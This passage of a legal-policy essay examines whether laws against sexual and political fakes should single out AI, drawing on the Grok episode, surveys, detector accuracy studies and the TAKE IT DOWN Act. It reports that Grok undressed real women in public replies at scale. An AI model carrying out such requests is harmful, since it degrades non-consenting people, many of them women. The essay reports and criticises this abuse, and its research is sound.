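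If Rini is right, AI causes a harm that cut-and-paste photo fakes never did, since people started to doubt video only once they knew that anyone could fake it. But an offence limited to AI fakes would do little about this harm, because it wouldn't apply to a politician who calls a real recording fake. Reliable records of where genuine files came from would help more.

### What happened with Grok

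The strongest evidence that AI changes the scale of abuse comes from Grok, whose fake nudes also prompted the second Swiss motion. On 29 December 2025, X users gained a feature for altering real photographs with Grok, and many asked it to undress women. The Independent reported that X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on 14 January. The standalone Grok app reportedly still undressed real people after that, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

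Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, contrast abuse through Grok with earlier abuse. Someone who wanted a fake nude used to have to find a tool, obtain pictures of the woman, generate the image in private and then post it somewhere else. On X, a user could reply to a woman's own photograph with a short request, and Grok would generate the image and publish it under the photograph.

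Several groups tried to count the images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made in the first 11 days, and used AI to help classify them. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the Center judged 12,995 sexualised and scaled that result up to the full 4.6 million. The New York Times (2026) made a more conservative estimate. Fontana and colleagues started after the restrictions and used a stricter test.

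| Count | Images covered | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Grok's images, 29 December to 9 January | Any sexualised image of a man, woman or child | 65%, or about 3 million |
| The New York Times | Grok's image posts over nine days | Images that probably sexualised women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Fontana and colleagues | 50,041 public conversations with an image from Grok, 19 February to 27 March | Explicit requests to sexualise a real person that Grok carried out | About 3%, or 1,526 conversations |

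The drop from 65% to 3% doesn't show that the restrictions worked. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* points out that the Center didn't look at the requests or the original photographs, or try to establish consent. The Center's total could include invented people and users who posted pictures of themselves. It is an upper estimate of the abuse in the period it covers, not a count of fake nudes made without consent.

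Fontana and colleagues were more careful about what they counted. They used ten accounts to check Grok's public replies at random times, and collected about two million conversations. An AI model flagged 2,643 in which Grok seemed to have sexualised a real person on request, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526. In 57 of these, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. The other 1,469, or 2.94% of the total, probably lacked consent. However, the reviewer could judge only by the wording of the request, and other people would have classified some of the conversations differently.

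Even so, the scale is far beyond what people could do by hand. The Center's estimate works out to about 190 images a minute. The man in the Photoshop test case takes an evening to make each composite. At that pace, one person would need more than 8,000 years to make three million. The New York Times reported that Grok's output in those few days exceeded the collections of sexual deepfakes on other websites.

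Fewer people made the requests than such totals suggest. In the sample Fontana and colleagues studied, 839 users accounted for all the confirmed cases, and the nine most active accounted for a fifth of them. About 81% of the targets looked feminine. Nearly a quarter seemed to be private individuals, but that figure is unreliable because the AI model that sorted targets by public role was right only about half the time.

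Many requests were for something short of nudity, such as a transparent dress, a wet shirt, a bunny costume or a different pose. Users often asked for these edits in several steps, and changes that look trivial on their own added up to a sexual picture. Someone with Photoshop could make any of the same edits, but would have to redo the work for each new version.

### How common fakes are with and without AI

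The Grok counts don't cover fakes made without AI, but a more recent survey does. Umbach and four colleagues asked 7,231 adults in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States about their own behaviour. Hedrih (2026), in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*, reports that 3.2% admitted making, sharing or threatening to share AI-made sexual images of someone without consent. A further 1.4% admitted doing the same with images digitally altered without AI, and 0.5% weren't sure whether AI was involved.

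This may be the most useful result for legislators choosing a definition. If few people used both AI and other tools, an AI-only offence would miss about three in ten of those who knew which kind they had used. The survey counts people, not images, so AI fakes could still far outnumber the rest. It also relies on people admitting to abuse and knowing how their software works. But it would have to greatly overstate the number of offenders who didn't use AI before a legislature could safely ignore them.

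The balance has probably shifted towards AI in recent years. An earlier paper by Umbach found that only 1.2% of respondents said someone had made a sexual deepfake of them, compared with the 8.0% who reported digitally altered images in 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2.2% for a survey of similar size, also in ten countries. Even the higher figure suggests that ordinary editing accounted for most fake nudes at the time. However, the questions were worded differently, and victims often don't know which tool someone used.

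Surveys of young people vary too widely to give a reliable trend. *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), by Thorn, a US group that works against child sexual abuse, covered 1,200 people aged 13 to 20, and 6% said they had been victims. Flynn and colleagues cite another study in which 36.3% of those aged 13 to 17 said someone had used AI to make sexual images of them. Differences of that size come from how researchers recruit participants and word their questions, so neither number is strong evidence.

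Perpetrators' stated motives are better evidence that AI creates new offenders. In Umbach's survey, people most often said that they made sexual deepfakes to experiment with the technology or to show off. The perpetrators whom Flynn and colleagues interviewed gave similar reasons. One of them, Luca, searched on Google, clicked on a tool and put the picture in. Another, Malik, was surprised by how easy it was. Neither man seems likely to have spent hours editing a photo by hand.

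AI also makes threats more credible. In Umbach's survey, 0.3% of participants admitted threatening to share altered images that didn't exist. A victim who had never posed for an intimate picture could once easily dismiss such a bluff, but now she knows that the person threatening her could make the image immediately.

A criminal offence alone can't deal with the growth in numbers, which is a reason to regulate tools and platforms too. The law firm Mills & Reeve (2026) noted in *What does the law have to say about Grok, digital undressing* that the English sharing offence was difficult to enforce against so many users in the Grok episode, and that action against the platform was more practical. Fontana and colleagues also cite a 2026 study of three forums where people make sexual fakes, which found that a new US regulation hadn't reduced the activity there.

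### Cheapfakes in elections

The evidence that AI has transformed the problem is much weaker in politics. In May 2019, someone slowed footage of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, to about three-quarters speed, similar to the slowed speech in the test cases. She seemed to slur her words, and the clip drew millions of views on Facebook.

Weeks after the Pelosi video alarmed politicians, the House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on deepfakes. Representative Adam Schiff told the committee that the technology had "the capacity to disrupt entire campaigns", according to Tech Policy Press' *Exploring Legal Approaches to Regulating Nonconsensual Deepfake Pornography*. But the Pelosi video was made without AI, so an AI-only law passed in response wouldn't have covered it. Meanwhile, a 2019 study cited in the article found that about 96% of deepfake videos online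 were pornographic.

Deepfakes played a smaller part in the 2020 election than many people had feared. Nieman Lab's explanation at the time was that convincing ones were still difficult to make and liars had easier methods. By 2024 deepfakes were much easier to make, but cheapfakes remained more common. The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes from elections around the world that year. They found that half weren't meant to deceive anyone, and that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to replace with content made without AI. They also cited the News Literacy Project, a US education non-profit, which had found cheapfakes about seven times as often as AI-made content in its collection of misinformation about the 2024 US election.

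Such collections contain only the fakes that someone noticed. A cheapfake is easy to expose once a journalist finds the original footage, but a good AI fake may have no original, so the collections may undercount AI fakes. The counts also don't measure how many people saw or believed the fakes.

The 2024 evidence is two years old, and fakes have become more ambitious. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly announcing that she had withdrawn from the race. She won easily. One failed fake is little evidence of how often campaigns now use AI, or of what might happen in a closer contest. But anyone who wants an election law limited to AI still has to justify that limit, because such a law would have missed most of the misleading recordings that people found in 2024.

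### Whether deepfakes involve a distinct wrong

A deepfake might wrong someone in a special way even if it causes no more measurable harm than a cruder fake. In *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, Adrienne de Ruiter (2021) argues that deepfakes are morally suspect but not always wrong. She judges them by whether the person shown would object to the portrayal, whether it deceives viewers and what its maker intended. She thinks their most distinctive wrong is using digital data of someone's face or voice to portray them in a way they would not accept. She argues that we should have a moral right against this kind of manipulation because our faces and voices are so closely tied to our identity.

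De Ruiter's account is about deepfakes, but its central objection is to using a person's digital data to portray them in a way they would reject, which doesn't depend on AI. The man who makes the Photoshop composite does this with pictures of his colleague, and the opponent who slows the candidate's speech does it by making him sound drunk. The lookalike actor fits less well, because the campaign worker uses none of the candidate's data. As a statute, de Ruiter's principle would come closest to a law that covers any digital means and includes a realism test.

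Carl Öhman's *Introducing the Pervert's Dilemma* (2020) starts from a puzzle. Most people think it is wrong to make a pornographic deepfake of someone, even if the maker never shows it to anybody. Most also accept that people may have private sexual fantasies about others. It is hard to explain why only the deepfake is wrong, because both involve an imagined sexual scene, based on a real person's appearance, for one person's private enjoyment.

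Unlike a thought, a file might leak, but that risk doesn't explain why making the file would still seem wrong if the man deleted it at once. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (2024) offers another explanation, taken from the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, that making the image already invades sexual privacy because it exploits a person's sexual identity for someone else's gratification. A fantasy arguably does that too, so this mostly leaves the difference unexplained.

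Öhman's own solution is to consider deepfake pornography as a social practice rather than judge each case in isolation. He argues that this practice overwhelmingly uses women and helps to degrade them, and that someone who makes a deepfake takes part in it, whereas private fantasies don't play the same role.

This account depends on AI indirectly. A few composites made at home would hardly amount to a social practice, but millions of images from a tool built into a social network do. Once the practice exists, someone who makes a fake with Photoshop contributes to it just as someone who uses a generator does. Öhman's argument helps explain why legislators became concerned when they did, and why England now punishes making a fake nude as well as sharing it.

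An argument based on the degradation of women also assumes that most victims are women, and the evidence for that is mixed. The Grok data fit this claim well. But in the ten-country survey, 9.4% of men and 6.6% of women reported digitally altered sexual images of themselves, and people who admitted sharing AI fakes in the later survey more often said the fakes showed men than women. Women did report greater harm from image-based abuse. The argument can still hold, but it would need to rely on the severity and meaning of the abuse as well as the number of victims.

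Public opinion falls between Öhman's two starting points. In *It's still abuse*, Henry, Beard and Given (2026) gave short invented cases to the same 7,231 people whom Umbach surveyed. Participants strongly condemned sexual deepfakes, but found them less unacceptable if the maker kept them for personal use than if he meant to distribute them, and less unacceptable if the target was a celebrity than if she was an intimate partner. The law can draw both distinctions without mentioning AI, because they depend on what the maker intends to do with a fake and who the target is.

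### The missing comparison

For intimate images, the research on labels and on victims supports an offence that applies however the image was made, while the Grok episode supports extra rules for tools and platforms. For elections, the experiments and the counts of cheapfakes are evidence against limiting the law to AI. An AI-only offence has the least support, but mostly because researchers have compared deepfakes with real images or text rather than with equally convincing fakes made without AI, which is the comparison needed to settle the dispute.

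Researchers could test that directly by showing everyone the same fake picture or video and telling some participants it was made with AI, others it was made by hand, and the rest nothing. They could then measure whether people believed it, what they thought of the person shown and how harshly they judged the maker. Barari and colleagues came close, because some of their participants saw an impersonator act out the Warren scandal, but the clip was openly presented as an impersonation.

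Measuring the harm to victims would take a different kind of study, such as a large survey asking them how realistic the fakes were, how many there were, how far they spread and, if they knew, how they were made. If victims of AI fakes fared worse than victims of other fakes in otherwise similar cases, that would be a good reason for heavier sentences and perhaps for a separate offence. If the difference disappeared once researchers allowed for the number of images, the extra harm would come from scale, and regulating the tools would be the better response.

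Every year or two, researchers should also repeat Umbach's question about fakes made without AI. The share of fakes made that way may fall almost to zero as AI spreads into ordinary photo editors, in which case an AI-only offence would leave out very few victims.

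## Whether a court has to know how the image was made

Even if people used AI to make nearly every fake in circulation, an AI-only offence would also require prosecutors to prove beyond reasonable doubt that someone used AI to make the image. A defendant who admitted posting a convincing fake nude could be acquitted by raising doubt about whether AI was used. How often that would happen depends on what evidence people leave behind and how much experts can learn from a file alone.

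### What prosecutors must prove

Proving that a picture is fake doesn't prove that AI made it. If police find the original nude photograph onto which a man pasted a colleague's face, they know the composite is fake, but not whether he used AI to blend the edges.

Italy's AI-only offence requires a prosecutor to prove that a picture is fake and that it was made with AI. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a prosecutor may have to prove that the picture is fake but never has to identify the software used. England's sharing offence doesn't require proof of either.

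The best evidence usually comes from the suspect's own devices and accounts. James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, became the first person convicted under the TAKE IT DOWN Act when he pleaded guilty in April 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, he had installed more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based AI models on his phone.

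Having an app doesn't prove that someone used it to make a particular picture. Investigators need evidence that connects the two, such as a saved prompt, an account history or an upload of the victim's photograph minutes before the fake appeared. An AI company may still hold these records after a suspect has deleted his copies, unless he ran the model on his own computer.

Victims can supply some of the proof. Beck's *Fake Images and Real Victims* describes how one of Strahler's former girlfriends received nude pictures from unknown numbers. She recognised some as photographs she had taken herself. Videos of her having sex with various men, including her father, looked glossy and mismatched, and the body in them didn't resemble hers. She had never seen some of the other images, which showed her changing her clothes and using the bathroom. A woman can swear that she never took part in a sexual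 scene, but she can't rule out that a hidden camera recorded her undressing in her own home.

Police questioned Strahler two days after she went to them, and they said he admitted sending the messages. They later searched his phone and found that he had targeted two more women he used to date.

The original photographs can also show that a picture is fake. In May 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged Cornelius Shannon and Arturo Hernandez with publishing hundreds of albums of sexual deepfakes. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* alleges that Hernandez's albums contained ordinary pictures of women that morph into nude or sexual ones. Both men are presumed innocent, but if the allegation is true, the albums are good evidence that the sexual images are fake, whatever software Hernandez used.

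Gazis and colleagues describe signed metadata and watermarks, which help establish where a file came from, however real it looks. A valid mark from an AI company is strong evidence that its system was involved in producing the file, but a missing mark proves very little. A screenshot can strip out metadata, many tools never add a mark, and California and the EU only began requiring marks in August.

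### When only the file survives

When police can't identify who made a fake, they may still catch someone else who posted it. Suppose the fake of the former colleague spreads from an anonymous account, and police trace a man who reposted it. His phone shows that he downloaded the picture and uploaded it again, but it has no prompts or editing files because he didn't make the picture.

Under the English sharing offence, the prosecutor can still rely on the picture, the upload and the colleague's evidence that she didn't consent. An AI-only publishing offence would require the prosecutor to prove how a stranger made the picture. The colleague can say that she never posed for it, but she doesn't know what software produced it.

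Even a known maker can leave the method unclear, as Patrick Carey did on Long Island and Anthony Rotondo did in Australia.

Authorities sometimes act against the website instead. According to Beck, the Justice Department announced in June 2026 that it had used the TAKE IT DOWN Act against CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which published sexual fakes of famous women. The U.S. Department of Justice's *International law enforcement operation leads to seizure of websites* (2026) announced the October seizure of two websites that carried child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. A seizure can take thousands of pictures offline without anyone having to find out how each was made.

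But it doesn't convict the people who made them. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) reports that experts warn these cases are getting harder to prosecute.

### How well detection software works

If no other evidence of how the image was made survives, the prosecution has to rely on the file itself. Detection software estimates whether the file's statistical patterns are more typical of a camera or microphone than of an AI generator. Gazis and colleagues call detection an arms race, because new generators leave different traces and each platform's compression changes the signal. They add that many detectors fail in real use because their makers treat all deepfakes as a single problem.

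In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2025) tested deepfake detectors on material that had circulated online in 2024, including 1,975 images and 45 hours of video. On a standard measure of how well they separate real files from fake ones, openly available detectors scored 45% lower for images and 50% lower for video than they had on older test sets. The best commercial detectors did better, with an accuracy of about 82% for images, 78% for video and 89% for sound. The researchers put the accuracy of human forensic analysts at about 90%.

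Generators and detectors have both changed since 2024, so these figures don't measure today's best software. They are still more relevant to a court than results from clean laboratory samples, because the files had been copied and compressed, as real evidence is.

The chance that a flagged image is AI-made depends on both the detector's accuracy and how likely the image was to be AI-made before the test, so an accuracy of 82% doesn't mean that the chance is 82%. Suppose the best image detector makes mistakes equally often on both kinds of image, so that it catches 82% of AI images and wrongly flags 18% of the others. The table applies those rates to 1,000 images, first where half are AI-made and then where a tenth are.

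| | Starting probability 50% | Starting probability 10% |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made images | 500 | 100 |
| AI-made images that the detector flags | 410 | 82 |
| Other images that it wrongly flags | 90 | 162 |
| Chance that a flagged image is AI-made | 410 of 500, or 82% | 82 of 244, or 34% |

American courts generally refuse to put a number on proof beyond reasonable doubt, but lawyers who do often suggest 90% or 95%. The probability that a flagged image is AI-made falls below 90% in both columns, and in the second column the image is probably not AI-made. To reach 95%, a detector that catches 82% of AI images could wrongly flag only about 4% of other images if the starting probability were 50%, and about 0.5% if it were 10%.

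Other evidence can greatly raise the starting probability that an image was AI-generated. If police have found the prompts a defendant wrote and the photograph he uploaded, the court hardly needs a detector. Detection software matters most when only the file survives, but its result is also least convincing then. Running several detectors helps less than one might expect, because they may make the same mistakes.

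An AI-only offence also requires a finer distinction than most detection work does. Software trained to tell generated pictures from photographs may not be able to tell a generated picture from a skilled Photoshop composite, and the defendant's guilt could depend on that difference.

Courts could still make better use of detection tools. In *Winning the Race*, the lawyer Gary Rinkerman proposes a readily available detection service, with competing tools to check its results. This would help defendants who can't afford an expert, and it might expose a detector's weaknesses before a jury relied on it. A human analyst can also give the jury more than a score to assess by explaining what looks wrong in a picture, such as a seam at the jaw or shadows that don't match.

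### Where AI begins

Even with better detectors, a court would still have to decide how much AI makes a picture AI-made. Meding and Sorge examined this question under the EU's AI Act by following a digital photograph from the camera sensor to the finished picture. Most sensors record only one of three colours at each point, so software has to fill in the other two. It usually also reduces noise, corrects lens distortion and sharpens edges, often without the photographer noticing. AI increasingly does some of this work.

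Some Samsung phones go much further. They recognise the moon and add detail that the camera could not have captured. Meding and Sorge don't consider the result a deepfake in itself, since the moon really looks like that. But the same feature can add lunar detail to something that isn't the moon, as one user showed by photographing a computer screen.

Google's Best Take feature is harder to classify. It takes several photographs within about ten seconds and can replace one person's face in a group picture with a better version from another shot. Every face is real, but the group never looked like that at any one moment. Usually nobody would mind, but Meding and Sorge imagine a group laughing at a joke at one member's expense. That person stops smiling, and the software restores the smile. They conclude that the picture may well be a deepfake under the Act.

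The Act's exceptions don't draw a clear line either. One exempts providers from marking "standard editing", which the Act never defines. Another exempts systems that don't substantially alter the input data. To show the weakness of that test, Meding and Sorge edited a photograph in two ways, adding a pistol in one version and slightly changing the brightness around a hand in the other. The two edits were exactly the same size by a common measure of average pixel change.

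Most of these examples concern labelling, where a mistake might lead to a fine for a company. In a criminal trial, the same uncertainty could determine whether someone goes to prison. Suppose the man in the Photoshop case cuts out his colleague's face by hand, then uses an AI tool to match the skin tones. If any use of AI counts, even automatic dust removal could make a handmade composite legally AI-generated. If AI must have done most of the work, the court has to establish how much of the image he made by hand.

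Ordinary production methods make it difficult to reconstruct how an image was made. In the mixed workflows that Gazis and colleagues describe, the final retouching and compression can leave their own traces, such as odd compression patterns. But those may show only that someone edited the file, not that AI generated part of it.

Technology-neutral laws don't distinguish AI-generated images from other realistic depictions, but many still distinguish real images from fabricated ones. A genuine nude photograph could count as either if an app has slimmed the body or smoothed the skin.

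### Separate offences in the TAKE IT DOWN Act

In the United States, the boundary between real and fake images matters most in Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which has separate offences for each. Its definition of a digital forgery gives an open list of methods and includes altered versions of real pictures. The result must be "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual" to a reasonable person.

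Both sets of offences cover knowingly publishing an image through an online service. The two sets differ mainly in how they treat privacy, consent and threats.

| | Authentic images | Digital forgeries |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy or consent, for adults | The publisher knew, or should have known, that the person reasonably expected privacy when someone created or obtained the image | The person did not consent to publication |
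| Other elements, for adults | The person had not voluntarily exposed the content in a public or commercial setting; it is not a matter of public concern; the publisher intended harm or caused it | The same |
| Intent, for children | To abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire | The same |
| Maximum prison term for publishing | 2 years for an adult's image, 3 for a child's | The same |
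| Maximum prison term for threatening to publish | 2 years for an adult's image, 3 for a child's | 18 months for an adult's image, 30 months for a child's |

*The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing, points out that the government has to prove each element of an offence beyond reasonable doubt. If nobody can say whether a picture is real, prosecutors can charge both offences and let the jury decide between them. This works if the evidence at trial shows whether the picture is real.

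If publishing a real image and publishing a fake one are separate offences, a prosecution fails when the jury can't be sure which kind the image is. Suppose a jury is certain that a man posted a nude of his former partner to humiliate her, that she had a right to privacy and that she never agreed to publication, but thinks there is a 60% chance that the picture is fake. The jurors can't convict him of publishing a fake, because 60% is far below the standard of proof. They can't convict him of publishing a real image either, although they are sure he did one or the other. A defendant can try to create this doubt by claiming that a real photograph is AI-generated.

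Prosecutors may be able to get round the problem by arguing that the forgery offence covers real photographs too. The definition of a forgery doesn't expressly require the scene to be false, and a phone photograph is also made with software and can't be told apart from an authentic depiction. A court would probably reject this argument, since a genuine photograph isn't a forgery in ordinary English and the separate offence would lose most of its purpose.

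Prosecutors could instead use the offence for authentic images. The word "authentic" is in its heading, but its text refers only to an "intimate visual depiction", which the Congressional Research Service thinks may include altered images. But for adults, the prosecutor would still have to show that the person reasonably expected privacy when someone obtained or created the image. That would be hard to prove for a fake built from public social media photographs. The argument is stronger for images of children, because the offence has no privacy element in those cases.

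The Act punishes anyone who "knowingly" publishes a digital forgery but doesn't define "knowingly". American courts often read the word as applying to the facts that make the conduct criminal, so a man who reposts someone else's fake could say that he thought the picture was real. If a court accepted that he had to know it was fake, he might escape the forgery offence because of his mistake, and the offence covering authentic pictures because the picture was fake.

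The difference in penalties for threats is even odder. The maximum sentence is two years for threatening to post a real nude photograph and 18 months for threatening to post a fake. But a man can threaten to post a nude that doesn't exist. If he never says whether he has a real photograph or plans to make a fake, there may be no fact for the court to find about which threat he made.

Strahler was convicted despite these problems. He had sent women both real and AI-generated nudes. Prosecutors didn't have to classify every picture as real or AI-generated because they also charged him with cyberstalking, which doesn't depend on how a picture was made. Cole (2026) reports in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that he was sentenced to 15 years in September. The Act allows at most two years for publishing a forgery of an adult, so most of that sentence was for his other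 crimes, which included making obscene images of children.

The Act may also not cover some private sharing. It doesn't define "publish", and the Congressional Research Service notes that a court could decide the word excludes sending a picture to one person by email or direct message. That limit would apply to both real and fake images.

### Removing images and suing over them

Platforms can't investigate each image as a court would, and the Act mostly doesn't require them to. Since 19 May 2026, they have had 48 hours from a valid request to remove an intimate image and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The person shown has to sign the request, identify the image, give contact details and state a good-faith belief that publication was not consensual, but doesn't have to say whether the image is real. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency,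 enforces the duty.

The Act's wording leaves it unclear, however, whether platforms have to remove digital forgeries. The removal section mentions only an "intimate visual depiction", whereas the criminal section distinguishes this from a "digital forgery". According to the Congressional Research Service, a court could infer from the separate terms that platforms don't have to remove forgeries. But it could also treat a forgery as a type of intimate visual depiction, because the Act defines it that way.

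The second reading is much stronger. The Act's full name includes the phrase "Technological Deepfakes on Websites and Networks", and the FTC accepts complaints about platforms that leave deepfakes up. The narrow reading would require a platform to work out within two days whether a picture was genuine, and would let the platform leave up any picture it decided was fake.

One drawback of removing images without establishing their origin is that a platform may not check much else either. The National Association of Attorneys General, which represents the states' chief legal officers, contrasts the TAKE IT DOWN Act with US copyright law. Copyright law lets people contest the removal of something they posted, and it penalises false claims. The Act does neither, and it protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith.

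The same uncertainty about terms affects victims who want to sue. In 2022 Congress gave people a federal right to sue for money or a court order against someone who discloses their intimate images without consent. That law uses the term "intimate visual depiction" but doesn't expressly mention altered or digitally created images, and the association considers it unsettled whether victims of fakes can use it. Congress created separate forgery offences in 2025 without amending the civil law, which suggests that the civil law covers only real images. However, the 2025 definition of a forgery suggests the opposite.

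If a law lets people sue only over real images, a woman has to convince the court that the naked body in the picture is hers. The man she is suing can defend himself by saying he made the picture with AI. She only has to show that the picture is more likely real than not, so uncertainty about it is less of an obstacle than in a criminal trial. But she still has to claim that it is real, which she may not know.

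The DEFIANCE Act, a bill that would guarantee victims of digital forgeries a federal civil claim, would settle this dispute. An earlier version stalled in the House in 2024, and the Senate passed a new one in January 2026. Some states, including New York, already let victims sue over both real and fake images, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act leaves those state claims in place.

### The case for keeping the offences separate

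People who favour separate offences can reply that the two kinds of image raise different legal issues. When someone leaks a real photograph, a court can reasonably ask how he got it and whether the victim expected privacy. Those questions hardly apply to a nude that he fabricated from public pictures, and the free speech arguments about false statements differ from those about true ones. Separate offences let legislators fit the elements of each offence to the wrong it covers, and if a court strikes down one offence, the other can remain in force.

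They can add that problems of proof will seldom decide a case, since most defendants leave evidence. The first prosecutions support this. Strahler made admissions, and his phone was full of AI tools. Hernandez allegedly kept the original pictures in the same albums as the fakes. Shannon allegedly posted a profile picture that the FBI matched to his driving records, according to Beck.

These three cases are a poor sample, because prosecutors begin with prolific offenders and strong evidence. Beck doubts that the Act will work as well against isolated fakes by former boyfriends, classmates and colleagues. A man who makes one picture, posts it from a new account and deletes the app leaves much less evidence.

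The reply is still a fairly convincing defence of separate offences for real and fake images, because victims can often say which pictures are genuine, and the source photographs may prove the rest. It is a less convincing defence of an AI-only offence, because the victim usually can't testify about what software was used, and using AI instead of ordinary editing doesn't wrong her in a different way.

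Congress could keep the distinction between real and fabricated images without requiring jurors to agree on which kind the defendant published. American jurors generally have to agree on the elements of a crime, but not on the means by which the defendant committed it. A statute could create one offence of publishing an intimate image without consent, and list real and fabricated images as two means of committing it. Jurors who were sure of everything except the image's origin could then convict, and the judge could still consider its origin at sentencing.

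## How realistic a depiction must be, and which edits and imitators are left out

A law that applies regardless of the tool used still needs a limit, or it would cover every cartoon and caricature. Most legislatures set that limit by how convincing the depiction is. The wording varies, and small differences can determine whether the law covers a badly made fake, or a convincing one with the word "fake" printed on it.

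### Four tests, from strictest to loosest

Suppose the man in the test cases posts three fake nudes of his former colleague. The first is crude, with clashing skin tones and a visible seam at the neck. The second is convincing but has "AI-generated" printed across it. The third is just as convincing and unmarked, but he says in the caption that it is fake. The table shows the likely result under each test.

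| Test | Example | Crude fake | Watermarked fake | Fake with an honest caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable from an authentic image | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Not covered | Doubtful | Probably covered |
| Likely to deceive a reasonable person | Minnesota's election law | Usually not covered | Usually not covered | Usually not covered |
| Appears to be a photograph or film | English sharing offence | Doubtful | Covered | Covered |
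| Person readily identifiable | RAINN's model text | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The U.S. Congress chose the strictest test, under which a digital forgery must be "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" to a reasonable person who views it as a whole. Read literally, this excludes any fake with a flaw that an ordinary viewer would notice. James Strahler could have argued that the law didn't cover his glossy, mismatched videos, but he pleaded guilty, so no court had to decide.

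The words "as a whole" make it unclear whether the test covers a watermarked fake. A mark printed across the picture is part of it, which suggests that a reasonable person would take the mark into account and recognise the fake. A prosecutor could reply that people print words on genuine photographs too, and that the body underneath still looks real. A caption raises less doubt because it isn't part of the depiction. So the man might escape the forgery offence by printing a warning on the picture but not by typing it below, although neither warning helps the colleague. Legislators who use this test for sexual images should therefore state that labels make no difference, as France did.

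A test of likely deception is looser in one respect, because an imperfect fake can still fool someone scrolling quickly on a phone. But it gives more weight to labels, because whether people believe a picture depends on everything they see with it, including the caption. That suits an election law, since a voter who knows that a clip is fake hasn't been misled about the candidate. It suits a sexual offence much less well, which is the weakness of Italy's deception requirement. Labels also get lost. If a friend posts a screenshot of the picture without its caption, the friend may have broken the law while the man who made the fake has not.

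England's test depends on whether the image looks like a photograph. It can look like one even when everybody knows it is fake, so a watermark or caption doesn't help the person who made it. A cartoon is clearly outside the offence, but a crude fake is harder to classify. Pasting one photograph onto another usually produces something that still looks like a photograph, though a clumsily altered one. The maker's lawyer could argue that it doesn't appear to show the woman naked, only her face stuck onto somebody else's body. This argument gets stronger as the seam becomes more obvious.

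The loosest test requires only an identifiable person, however unrealistic the depiction. RAINN's model text uses this test, so it covers all three fakes and the cartoon. Tennessee's ELVIS Act similarly protects any voice that is "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual". Such a broad definition can work if another element narrows the law, such as commercial use or intent to harm. Without one, the law would cover nearly every political cartoon.

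### Whether the reasonable person can still tell

Two of these tests depend on what a reasonable person would notice or believe, but people are poor at spotting fakes. In 2024, Diel and colleagues pooled 56 studies of human detection and found an average accuracy of about 56% for all media and 53% for still images. Guessing would score 50%. Most of those studies used weaker generators than people have now.

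A newer study of voices is no more encouraging. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) played 20 clips to 47 American listeners in December 2025. Five clips were genuine, five were wholly synthetic and ten were genuine recordings with synthetic passages spliced in. The listeners knew they were listening for fakes and had unlimited time to mark anything that sounded fabricated.

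Listeners marked only 8.3% of the wholly synthetic speech as synthetic, measured by running time, compared with 3.6% of the genuine speech. Their average confidence was 71.5%. They did somewhat better with the spliced clips, marking 29.3% of the synthetic passages, perhaps because they could compare them with the real voice on either side.

The study is small and covers only speech, so it can't show how often people would mistake a fake nude for a real one. It also probably overstates how well ordinary listeners spot fakes, since they have no reason to be suspicious when a recording appears in their feed.

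Poor detection affects the tests differently. If people can't tell fakes from real images, more fakes count as "indistinguishable" under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and its definition becomes easier to meet each year. Eventually nearly every fake made with a good generator will meet it. The test will then mainly exclude drawings, cartoons and poor work, which is tolerable because those are the depictions it was supposed to exclude.

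A test based on belief could become harder to satisfy as people learn that anyone can fake a video. A sensible viewer may become as unsure about every video as many people were about the fake Obama video. A defendant could argue that a reasonable person in 2026 doesn't believe an unverified clip of a candidate taking a bribe, however realistic it looks. If a court accepted that argument, the law would protect candidates less as fakes improved.

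The voice study gives some reason to doubt that this will happen soon. Erscoi and Kinnunen told some listeners that a hostile group was targeting the platform and told others that they were assessing a promising new technology. Neither the warning nor a label stating that a clip came from a verified source reliably affected how much synthetic speech people caught. General suspicion may affect what people believe about a particular recording less than the argument assumes.

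The same listeners rated synthetic voices as less expressive and more mechanical than real ones, though they rarely marked the synthetic ones as fake. Small changes in how a law words its realism standard could therefore matter in court. A juror might agree that a recording sounds a little odd and still think a reasonable person would believe it.

Jurors may also find a picture less convincing than its first viewers did. By the time they see it, everyone in the courtroom may be calling it a fake, and an expert may have enlarged it to point out the seam, whereas the colleague's friends saw it for a few seconds on a phone. A face swap that fooled people in 2019 may also look crude to jurors used to better ones. Legislators could address both problems by specifying that the test is how the image would have looked to an ordinary viewer, under ordinary viewing conditions, when the defendant published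 it.

A test that compares a depiction with authentic images holds up better than one based on whether viewers would believe it, because growing public distrust doesn't change whether a fake looks like a photograph. England's test has the same advantage.

### How drafters spare ordinary editing

Realism tests do not exclude ordinary photo editing from these laws, because a retouched wedding portrait or a holiday picture with a stranger removed from the background is entirely convincing. Drafters need another way to exclude such edits.

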